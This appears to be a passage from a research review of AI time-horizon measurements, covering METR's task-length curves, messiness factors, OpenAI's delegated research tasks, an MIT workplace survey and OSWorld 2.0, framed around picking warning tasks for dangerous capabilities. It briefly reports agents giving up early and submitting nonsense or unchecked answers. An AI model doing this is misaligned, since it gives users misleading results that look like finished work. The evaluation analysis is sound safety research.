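Running an agent several times on the same task gives information that the pooled curve lacks. If each task has a constant failure rate and the runs are independent, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task of the same kind succeeds. In the example above, both runs succeed on 6% of the harder one-hour tasks and 84% of the easier ones. The average is 45%, the same as the success rate of single runs on two-hour tasks.

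Two successes on a one-hour task would be as hard to get as one success on a task longer than two hours if the failure rate fell during a task, or shorter than two hours if it rose. When Zhao applied this test to GPT-5, two successes were equivalent to one success on a task 1.2 times as long in METR's original collection and 1.4 times as long in the enlarged one. The intervals around both estimates lie well below 2. Taken at face value, these results mean that GPT-5's failure rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of what Ord concluded.

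This result follows from how often repeated runs agree. If an agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on a given task, it is almost as likely to succeed twice as once. But the result depends on which tasks are included. It appeared for nine of the ten strongest systems on the enlarged collection, and for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

It also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. A long task may be harder from the start, for example because the agent has to read a larger program before changing anything. METR's public data can't settle this because it includes only one length for each task and only a final result for each run.

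Zhao tested the assumption on chains of arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result and two numbers from lists in the prompt. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the chain continued to step 48. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 steps by about 32 percentage points. The longer lists in the prompt were the largest cause of the drop for both models.

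When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the second half of the chain as a new task, its error rate fell back to about that of a short chain. The steps were identical, so the length of the task had made them harder. Checking at fixed points whether a run is still correct also shows directly whether failures become more or less frequent as the run goes on, and in some chains they became more frequent. The experiment covers two models and one artificial task, so it doesn't show that software tasks behave this way. But developers of agent tests could use the same design by writing tasks of different lengths that begin identically and checking progress partway through.

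### The hardest step

A rival explanation starts from the fact that a longer task is more likely to contain a step beyond the agent's ability. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, turns this into a simple model. The task draws random numbers in proportion to its length, one for the difficulty of each step, and the agent draws numbers in proportion to its ability. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Since each of the numbers is equally likely to be the highest, the chance of success is the agent's share of them:

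P = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is exactly METR's logistic curve, with the slope fixed at ln 2, or 0.69. METR's code produced slopes from 0.49 to 0.78 for 14 AI models, with an average of about 0.60. Errors in the human times would flatten the curve, which could explain why the average is below 0.69. The model also predicts similar slopes for all systems on the same tasks. In METR's comparison of curves, a logistic curve with one shared slope predicted left-out results best.

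For GPT-5, the hardest-step model gives an 80% horizon of 34 minutes, which is closer to the reported 25 minutes than the 44 minutes given by Ord's model. The hardest-step model has no more adjustable parameters than Ord's.

The way METR builds its tasks also favours this explanation. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, by a researcher who worked on the time-horizon study, notes that METR avoids long tasks that break down easily into short ones. Many of its long tasks are cryptography or machine learning challenges that require specialised knowledge. Repeated runs of the same task also give consistent results, which fits an agent failing because it cannot do a particular step. If failures came from independent slips, the agent would succeed on some runs and fail on others.

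Ududec's *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* provides further evidence that tasks have their own obstacles. It calculates the chance of success on a task by multiplying the chances of passing each step. This accounted for similarities between AI models that METR's curve had missed, but it didn't explain why success on certain tasks is correlated.

Both explanations are incomplete. The half-life proposal doesn't account for agents recovering from some mistakes, and the hardest-step model doesn't account for them sometimes failing on steps well within their ability. In a reply to the post, Ord suggested modelling a task as a sequence of steps with varying chances of success, which would include both explanations as extreme cases. On METR's tasks, the evidence favours large differences between tasks over a uniform risk per minute, though it can't show that a single step usually causes the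 failure.

### Predictions for longer tasks

Curves that agree on the 50% horizon can disagree widely elsewhere. All four below give GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 137 minutes.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 2 minutes | 44 minutes | 0.8% |
| Weibull, shape 0.65 | 12 seconds | 24 minutes | 9% |
| Hardest step | 1.4 minutes | 34 minutes | 12% |
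| Logistic, matched to the reported 80% horizon | 29 seconds | 25 minutes | 17% |

For a dangerous task that takes people 16 hours, the predicted success rate ranges from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 6, depending on the curve. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a task that agents now complete half the time would reach 99% success after about 22 months with a constant failure rate, but after about 34 months with the Weibull curve. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at very high success rates could take more than 10,000 tasks.

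Repeated attempts have different effects under the two explanations. If failures are independent slips, an agent with a 6% chance of success per attempt has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. In that case, testers should treat even rare successes as a warning, and results on shorter tasks of the same kind are a reasonable guide to longer ones. If the agent can't do one of the steps, more attempts help little, but the success rate may rise abruptly once a new system can do that step.

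If AI agents fail longer tasks because of a single hard step, human completion time would predict success only because longer tasks more often contain such a step. AI systems might then manage a long but routine break-in before a short one that requires finding an unknown flaw, which a tester relying on human time would not expect. Testing the hardest step on its own would give better warning, if the tester can identify that step.

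## Messy tasks and real research work

METR's software tasks come with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. Most real work has neither, so a four-hour job in an office or laboratory may be harder for an AI system than a four-hour task in METR's collection.

Kwa and colleagues read the records of failed runs and noticed that agents did badly when they couldn't easily check their own work. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function while limiting how often it probed for information. Agents also rarely looked for information before they needed it. In one task the instructions mentioned a file that documented an interface, but agents guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error. Of 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1, 16 ended because the agent gave up early and submitted nonsense or an answer it hadn't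 checked.

### The 16 messiness factors

To measure the effect of messiness, Kwa and colleagues gave specific definitions of 16 features that make real work harder than a typical test.

| Factor | When a task has it |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | It represents a complete real-world job or comes from a real problem, and nobody has cut it down to an easier part |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses |
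| Not easily reset | The agent can't easily get back to the starting state, even if it has done nothing obviously foolish |
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak practitioner has more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the score in the first half of the work |

Other factors include novel situations, environments that change on their own and real-time coordination. Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent in the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present.

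For each HCAST task, Kwa and colleagues then compared the AI systems' average success rate with the rate predicted from human completion time. Success rates fell by about 8.1 percentage points relative to this prediction for each additional messiness factor. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that remained after accounting for time (R² = 0.251).

The penalty converts roughly into human time. Near its horizon, a system with a slope of 0.6 loses about 15 points each time the task's length doubles. One messiness factor, at 8.1 points, therefore lowers success about as much as making the task 45% longer, and five factors lower it about as much as making the task six or seven times as long. The conversion is approximate because the 8.1 points are an average over strong and weak systems.

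The true effect of messiness may be smaller than measured. METR chose factors that it expected to trouble the models of the time, and it acknowledges that this could exaggerate the effect and make it a worse guide to later models. Longer tasks also tend to be messier, and the collection has very few short, messy tasks, so the effects of length and messiness are hard to separate.

AI success rates did not improve more slowly on messier tasks. Among tasks shorter than an hour, they rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy group. Messiness therefore seems to delay success more than prevent it. If time horizons kept doubling every 207 days, as they did from 2019 to 2025, one messiness factor would set AI systems back by about four months.

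However, even the messier group was not very messy. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If the penalty stayed at 8.1 points per factor, success on such a paper would be 47 to 96 points lower than on an average task of the same length. The penalty is unlikely to stay constant that far outside the data, but the finding of equal progress also covers only tasks with scores up to 8.

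### Automatic tests and human reviewers

Automated tests check whether code gives the right results. A project's maintainers also want code that others can read and extend, so they may reject a change that passes every test.

Kwa and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempt each of six issues from METR's own code at least five times. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work. A change scored 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework. On three of the six issues, every attempt scored 0. On another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1 every time and o1 averaged 0.85, while GPT-4o scored 0.

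One of the easiest issues for the maintainers involved adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer finished it in less than five minutes and a contractor in 93 minutes, but the three models failed in all 31 attempts. Kwa and colleagues observed that contractors often lacked knowledge of the tools, whereas the models had that knowledge but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase.

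The maintainers' grades were the only scores in this experiment, so it doesn't show how many changes would pass automatic tests but fail review. METR later examined that question using SWE-bench. According to a March 2026 note listed in its *Progress Report* (2026), many changes that pass the benchmark's tests would not be merged into the projects' main code. Success rates based on automatic tests therefore overstate how much usable work AI systems produce.

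Human review is also harder to standardise, because reliable grading depends on the few people who know the project well. On METR's issues, different maintainers' grades correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, but contractors' grades correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. Contractors also took 8 minutes to grade each attempt, compared with 3.5 for maintainers.

Untidy code matters less in tests for dangerous abilities, because an attacker needs a program that works and doesn't need a maintainer to approve it. An automatic test may therefore be the right standard for such tasks. Other kinds of messiness matter more to an attacker. For example, a single mistake can alert the defenders, and very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake.

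### Tasks that require judgment

Some work has no automatic test. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks from AI research that depend on judgment. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

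The first result shows a clear weakness but is a poor basis for tracking progress. If every design fails, the scores can't show whether newer models are getting closer to a useful design. Testers would need a finer scale or an easier version of the task to see improvement before the first success.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives more precise figures for a similar skill, how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs in which researchers strongly preferred one proposal. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

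With only 92 pairs, the 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 was clearly worse than the researchers and perhaps no better than chance. Yet comparing two proposals takes a person much less time than the programming tasks that recent models complete. If the time a task takes people determined its difficulty for AI, the comparison would be easy for these models.

Training may explain this inversion. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Tasks that METR can score automatically are also the easiest for developers to train on, so progress on them may overstate progress on other work that takes people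 just as long.

### Research tasks delegated at OpenAI

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers research tasks that staff delegated to AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how often the agents completed these tasks without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
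|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rates and human times are both estimates, which makes them weaker evidence than METR's timed attempts and fixed scoring rules. Agents still succeeded less often on the longer tasks in both months, so a time estimate has some predictive value for real research work too.

These figures can be put into METR's logistic curve by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

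| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80% horizons are less certain because they are much shorter than any task in the table.

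The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks researchers delegated changed, so the gains could reflect better models, better decisions about what to delegate, or both. Suppose agents complete 70% of routine three-hour tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If the routine share of delegated work rose from 22% to 60%, overall success would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

Success rates can also understate improvement if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work of the same length. In September, OpenAI said in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. A similar problem affected METR's follow-up study of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers kept tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed them up, so METR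 thinks the true effect was probably larger than the study's estimate.

Success also varies widely by kind of work. In a TechRadar article on OpenAI's data, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). This difference is larger than the effect of several doublings of task length, assuming both kinds of work take people about the same time. If the checks are much shorter, human time could explain part of the difference.

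OpenAI also said in its September report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because an agent may complete some tasks that take days and still fail most of the shorter ones.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

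OpenAI's internal time horizons are far shorter than those from METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap undermines influential forecasts of very rapid AI progress. Naam's view is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them, while real work is much messier.

Naam compares benchmark horizons with the companies' internal horizons at 80% success. The benchmark horizons are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For the same models, they are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading systems on September 1, 2026, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9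 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. The March and October success rates fit that claim for the 80% horizon, but they show much faster growth in the 50% horizon, so looking only at the 80% horizon misses most of the improvement in OpenAI's data.

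The gap also depends on the success rate. The table below compares the October estimates with a system that has a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 40 hours, which is about what recent models reach on METR's new collection.

| Success rate | OpenAI's delegated tasks | System with a 40-hour horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 minutes | 8 hours | 30 |
| 50% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 40 hours | 18 |
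| 10% | about 60 hours | about 500 hours | 8 |

The last row extends both curves a long way, but the gap narrows at lower success rates whenever the curve for real work is flatter than the other. The 80% rate is more useful to a manager deciding what to delegate without supervision than to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

### Replies to Naam

Naam responds to three objections: that ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks may be impossible.

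The objection to ECI weakens the largest ratios. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is extrapolated well beyond the 16 hours that METR could reliably measure with its older tasks, and is more than three times the 8 hours in the table above. But the 33-fold gap for matching models doesn't depend on that figure. METR's newer results and OpenAI's success rates give a similar gap without using ECI.

A large lead for Anthropic would matter only if OpenAI's and Google's results were unrepresentative of the industry. It would not explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's work than on benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check whether the results are representative, because Anthropic has not released equally detailed data. When METR assessed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D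 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Impossible tasks could have a much larger effect. METR had someone complete each task in its original collection at least once, which confirmed that all of them were possible. A task in live research may turn out to be impossible because an experiment rests on a mistaken idea or the agent lacks access to data it needs. If more than 20% of delegated tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length.

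Even a smaller share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible and the system has a slope of 0.6 on the rest. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it must complete 94% of the possible ones, which makes its 80% horizon a fifth as long as it would be if every task were possible. Its 50% horizon falls by only about a third.

Impossible tasks can't explain the whole gap, though. If 30% of OpenAI's two-to-eight-hour tasks were impossible, the October success rates on the remaining tasks would be 66% and 50%. The 80% horizon for those tasks would be about 77 minutes, and the 50% horizon would be about 5 hours 40 minutes. The 40-hour system's horizons would still be six or seven times as long.

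Much of the remaining gap may come from whose time is measured. METR's human times come mostly from people new to the code, while The Rundown AI describes OpenAI's tasks in terms of researchers' time. If those estimates assume researchers who already know the project, the same work would get a shorter estimate. Newcomers to METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The ratio is probably lower for tasks of several hours, because learning the code takes up less of the total time, but even a threefold difference would reduce the 18-fold gap at 50% success to sixfold.

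Under METR's estimate of the messiness penalty, a sixfold gap corresponds to about five extra messiness factors. To explain the gap, delegated research tasks would need an average messiness score of about 8, the highest score in METR's collection. That is plausible for live research. Ordinary errors in METR's human times would matter less, because the largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered would change the horizons by a factor of only 2.3.

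Naam's main practical point therefore holds. A 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean that a system can dependably take over a week, or even an afternoon, of a researcher's work. But the internal data don't show that METR's chart is wrong about the tasks it covers. They are also too limited to show that real-world progress is slow, because they cover only a few months and nobody outside the companies can separate improvements in the agents from changes in what researchers delegate.

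The gap is partly reassuring for early warning. If AI systems succeed on clean tasks well before messy ones of the same length, warnings based on clean tasks will tend to come early. That extra time disappears if the dangerous task is itself clean, such as finding a flaw in a program that the attacker can copy and test privately without limit.

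## Office work, computer use and other domains

Human completion time predicts AI success well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but most paid work isn't software. A tester who wants an alarm task in another field needs to know whether AI systems also become able to do that field's short tasks before its long ones. In the largest survey of other kinds of work, task length made surprisingly little difference to AI success.

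### The MIT survey of workplace tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI answers to 6,648 workplace tasks. The July 2026 revision of this study, from the MIT FutureTech research group, uses 60,845 grades for 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. In the title, a "crashing wave" means that models go quickly from failing to succeeding at tasks of one length, then at longer ones, while a "rising tide" means that they improve gradually at all lengths together.

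The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 selected those where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned them into scenarios of about 150 words with all the necessary information, and the models answered in at most 700 words. One five-minute task is to write out three restaurant bills after the till breaks, with different tax rates for food and alcohol. A one-week task is to design a nine-month training programme for future supervisors at a manufacturing firm.

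Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded five models' answers to each scenario, without knowing that AI had written them. Grades ran from 1 to 9 and reflected how a manager would see the answer. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as sufficient, meaning the manager could use the answer without edits. By that standard, 60% of answers succeeded, and 27% got a 9, meaning they were better than an average worker's.

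The human measure is the same person's estimate of how long the task would take, nearly always made after reading the answers. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and the middle 80% ranged from half an hour to 25 hours.

The fitted curve, with time in minutes, is

log odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(time)

This gives 63% success on one-hour tasks and 57% on ten-hour tasks. Newer models did better by about the same amount at every task length. Among the best models of each period, success on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

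### Comparing the slope with METR's

METR's slope is about 0.6 per doubling of human time. The MIT slope is 0.27 per tenfold increase, or about 0.08 per doubling, because a tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings.

| | Slope per doubling | Slope per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, single systems | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| METR's tasks, refitted by Mertens and colleagues | 0.33 | 1.08 |
| MIT survey | 0.08 | 0.27 |

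When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data, they got a slope only four times as steep as the one from their own MIT survey. The refitted slope is probably shallower than METR's because it pools all the models, and mixing very weak models with strong ones flattens the curve. Pooling matters less in the MIT survey, where most models' individual curves were no steeper than the pooled one. For a single system, the difference in steepness between the two datasets is therefore more than sevenfold.

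A slope this shallow makes the 50% time horizon almost useless for predicting which tasks will fail. Suppose two systems both have a ten-hour horizon, one with METR's slope and the other with the MIT slope.

| Human time | Success with METR's slope | Success with the MIT slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 98% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 88% | 57% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 12% | 43% |

The first system reliably completes most six-minute tasks but fails most 100-hour ones. The second fails more than a third of the six-minute tasks but completes nearly half of the 100-hour ones.

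In the survey, the pooled success curve falls to 50% at about 100 hours, which is longer than nearly all of the tasks. A rule that predicts success on every task shorter than this horizon would therefore predict success on almost all of them, but 40% of the answers failed. By a rough calculation, human time separates successes from failures with an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing. With METR's slope, the AUC would be about 0.78 on tasks with the same spread of times.

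Human task time only weakly predicts whether a single AI answer will succeed, and averaging over many answers hides this. When Mertens and colleagues sorted the tasks by length into 10 groups, time explained 91% of the variation in the groups' success rates. With 100 narrower groups, it explained 37%. For single answers, a comparable measure of fit was about 0.5%.

The kind of work was at least as informative about success as the length of the task. Success rates ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. On the fitted curve, task length would have to differ a thousandfold to produce a gap that large.

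A shallow slope also makes the horizon grow misleadingly fast, because a small improvement moves the 50% point a long way. On the study's curve for the best models, the 50% horizon rose from about 30 hours in the second quarter of 2024 to well over 1,000 hours in the third quarter of 2025, while the 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes. Horizons in the survey doubled every 2.7 months, but with METR's slope the same yearly gain in log odds would double them only about every 18 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates for this reason.

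They see the rising tide as fairly good news for workers, who would have several years to adapt. It is less helpful to someone choosing an alarm task, because if models improve on short and long tasks together, success on the short ones gives little advance warning of success on the long ones.

### Possible reasons for the shallow slope

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. One is that METR's collection includes tasks that take people only a few seconds, on which models almost never fail. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data lowered the refitted slope only from 1.08 to 0.99, so the range of task lengths explains little of the gap.

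Among tasks in the same occupation, the slope was even shallower, at 0.17 per tenfold increase in task duration, so combining many occupations doesn't explain the shallow slope either. The slope was statistically distinguishable from zero in 11 of 22 job families. The steepest, in personal care and service, was 0.39, a fifth of METR's. Computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of only 0.29, so the subject matter of METR's tasks can't explain its steep curve.

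Human grading probably contributes to the flat curve. Mertens and colleagues expect random grading errors to have little effect on their estimates, but wrong verdicts pull success rates towards 50% and flatten the curve. If graders gave the wrong verdict on one answer in five, a slope of 2.0 would fall to about 1.0. For grading errors alone to lower it to 0.27, about 41% of verdicts would have to be wrong, which is close to the 50% expected from random grading. The slope was still only 0.21 when success required a score of 9, so lenient standards aren't the cause.

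Errors in the time estimates are harder to dismiss. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to reduce the refitted METR slope to theirs, which they consider implausible. But their simulation treats the graders' estimates as the true times and adds more error to them. The estimates already contain error, so the true times must vary less than the estimates do. Allowing for that, a typical error of a factor of about 2.4 would be enough, which is close to the factor of 2.3 by which people typically differ on METR's tasks.

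If the errors were that large, the true times of the middle 80% of tasks would differ by a factor of about 7, while the estimates differ by a factor of 50. That is plausible, because GPT-5 was asked for scenarios that a good answer could cover in three pages. The survey can't confirm this or rule it out, because only one person estimated the time for each scenario.

The format of the tasks may be the most important cause. A person who spends a week on the training programme would presumably talk to managers, gather figures and revise the plan. The model receives the facts in the prompt and writes a few hundred words. The time estimate may therefore cover a week of work, while the grade covers a much smaller part of it. Short tasks can also leave less room for error. Nobody runs the training programme to see whether it works, but the restaurant bills have exact totals, and one model got them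 wrong by overcharging for a half-price starter.

Mertens and colleagues also suspect that the tasks themselves are part of the explanation, though for a different reason. METR's tasks tend to have one correct result, while much office work has many acceptable ones. They acknowledge that their format leaves out work with files, software and repeated conversations. They doubt that the word limit mattered much, because 84% of answers were under 600 words. That shows that the models rarely reached the limit, but not that a few hundred words can represent a week's work.

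### Computer use in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published in June, tests how well agents operate a computer and covers much of what the MIT survey leaves out. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by reading the reimbursement rules, finding receipts in an inbox, checking them against a bank account and filling in a form. New messages may change the requirements partway through. Scoring relies mostly on automatic checks of the final result, with an average of 27 per task.

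Two annotators gave a range of human times for each task, such as 10 to 30 minutes. Yuan and colleagues called a task easy for people if it takes less than half an hour and hard if it takes more than two hours. They called it easy for agents if five AI models averaged more than 70% of the available points, and hard if the models averaged less than 30%.

| Difficulty for people | Share of tasks hard for agents |
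|---|---|
| Hard | 76.3% |
| Medium | 57.4% |
| Easy | 44.4% |

Human time therefore puts the three groups in the right order, but only 11.1% of the easy tasks, meaning those that were quick for people, were also easy for agents. These percentages imply that there were nine easy tasks, four of which were hard for agents. With so few tasks, the true share that is hard for agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

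Yuan and colleagues attribute the mismatch to perception and timing. A person closes a moving pop-up without thinking, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. Agents also have trouble checking by eye whether an edited image or video came out right. Yuan and colleagues conclude that trends from software tasks carry over only partially to computer use.

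The results by model complicate this explanation. Of the six tasks with screens that keep changing, GPT-5.5 fully completed three and Claude Opus 4.7 two. Both models did much better on these tasks than they did overall, while the other three models completed none of them. GPT-5.5 got a passing score in a browser game by writing a script that read the screen and pressed the keys. An agent that has another way to do a task can avoid the difficulty, and an average over the five models does not show this.

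Human time looks like a much better predictor when only full completion counts.

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 completed 10 of the 46 tasks that take under 90 minutes but only one of the 38 that take at least 137 minutes. Tasks in the longer group take roughly four times as long as those in the shorter group. Given the success rate on the shorter tasks, METR's slope predicts about three successes on the longer ones, and the MIT slope predicts about seven. One success is compatible with METR's slope but hard to reconcile with the MIT slope. Long office tasks seem to be harder for AI when the agent has to carry out the whole job. Scoring may explain part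 of the drop if longer tasks have more checks to pass.

Agents have improved quickly since then. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best average share of points, at 54.8%. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. Full completion has risen more slowly, from 20.6% to 32.0% for Muse Spark 1.3 on a later version of the test, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*. These are averages over all tasks, so they don't show whether agents improved on the shorter ones first.

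### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR applied its time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. Its rule was to exclude any domain in which more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling, because METR considered the relationship between task length and success too weak there for a time horizon to be meaningful. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28. At the MIT survey's slope, doubling the length multiplies them by only about 1.08, so the survey would not qualify for a time horizon under METR's rule.

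METR also looked at other measures that might stand in for human time. The strength of the relationship varied widely.

| Benchmark | Human measure | Relationship with AI success |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | Rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes | Strong |
| Mock AIME (school mathematics contest) | Estimated division of a three-hour exam | Similar slope for weak and strong models |
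| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Average of two experts' times | Strong for GPT-4 Turbo, weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video | Weak |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Price of the job | Not significant for o1 |

The steep slope on LiveCodeBench is weaker evidence than it seems that human time predicts AI success, because the times are difficulty ratings converted into minutes. They come from one METR researcher's experience of easy, medium and hard problems. In these estimates, hard problems take five times as long as easy ones, but they would have to take about 40 times as long for the slope to match the one on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways that have little to do with length.

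On GPQA Diamond, the time experts needed became less predictive of model success as models came to answer nearly every question correctly. Faulty questions are one possible reason, though METR hadn't tested this. If most of a strong model's remaining errors are on questions with a wrong official answer, those errors will have little to do with how long experts needed. A measure that predicted success for earlier models can therefore fail for the newest ones, which are the models that matter for a warning.

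Video length also predicted success poorly. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video. But a person can skip through a video to find the answer, so the task can take less time than the video lasts. METR also ran GPT-4o mini on a second benchmark, which records how much of each video is needed to answer the question. Success fell by only 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of that length, which is indistinguishable from no effect. METR thinks this is because longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning.

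Even where human time predicts AI success within a domain, the same relationship can't be applied to another domain. METR estimated that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software, science questions and mathematics. The estimate is rough because METR had only overall scores for the computer-use benchmarks and assumed a slope of 0.6. Agents have since reached about 80% on one of those benchmarks, the original OSWorld, so the gap may have changed. But METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

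With a slope of 0.6, a system with a 100-minute horizon for software and a two-minute horizon for computer use would complete 61% of one-hour software tasks but only 16% of 14-minute computer-use tasks. If a dangerous task depends on working through websites and forms, a warning based on a programming task that takes people less time could therefore come years too early. A warning based on a computer-use task could come too late if the dangerous task is mainly programming.

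## Experts' ratings of software and security tasks

Timing skilled people is expensive, so many test makers instead ask experts to read a task and judge how hard it is. A tester choosing an alarm task needs these judgments to be right about individual tasks, because estimates that are correct on average can still put two tasks in the wrong order.

### Time estimates and measured times

Researchers have compared estimated and measured times for office work as well as software. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tests AI on the work of bankers, consultants and lawyers, and *FrontierFinance* (2026) tests it on financial modelling. For SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues converted each of the annotators' time ranges to a single number and timed engineers on six fixes.

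| Test | Average estimate | Average measured time |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, "under 15 minutes" (4 fixes) | 3.9 minutes | 33 minutes |
| SWE-bench Verified, "1 to 4 hours" (2 fixes) | 2 hours | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| APEX-Agents (96 tasks) | 1.70 hours | 1.37 hours |
| FrontierFinance | 12.5 hours | over 18 hours |

Time estimates can be too high or too low. In *APEX-Agents*, experts who had not worked on the tasks did them from scratch, and the estimates were 24% too high. In *FrontierFinance*, the estimates were about 31% too low. The finance professional who made them imagined working efficiently in a familiar routine, but the analysts who did the tasks had to follow an unfamiliar marking scheme.

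Errors of this size would hardly matter on a scale that runs from seconds to days, but averages don't show the errors on single tasks. The *FrontierFinance* estimates ranged from 8 to 16 hours, a factor of two, while the analysts took between 6.5 and 35 hours, a factor of more than five. Some of that variation came from whether the analyst had done similar work before and from extras such as slides, and had little to do with the task's complexity.

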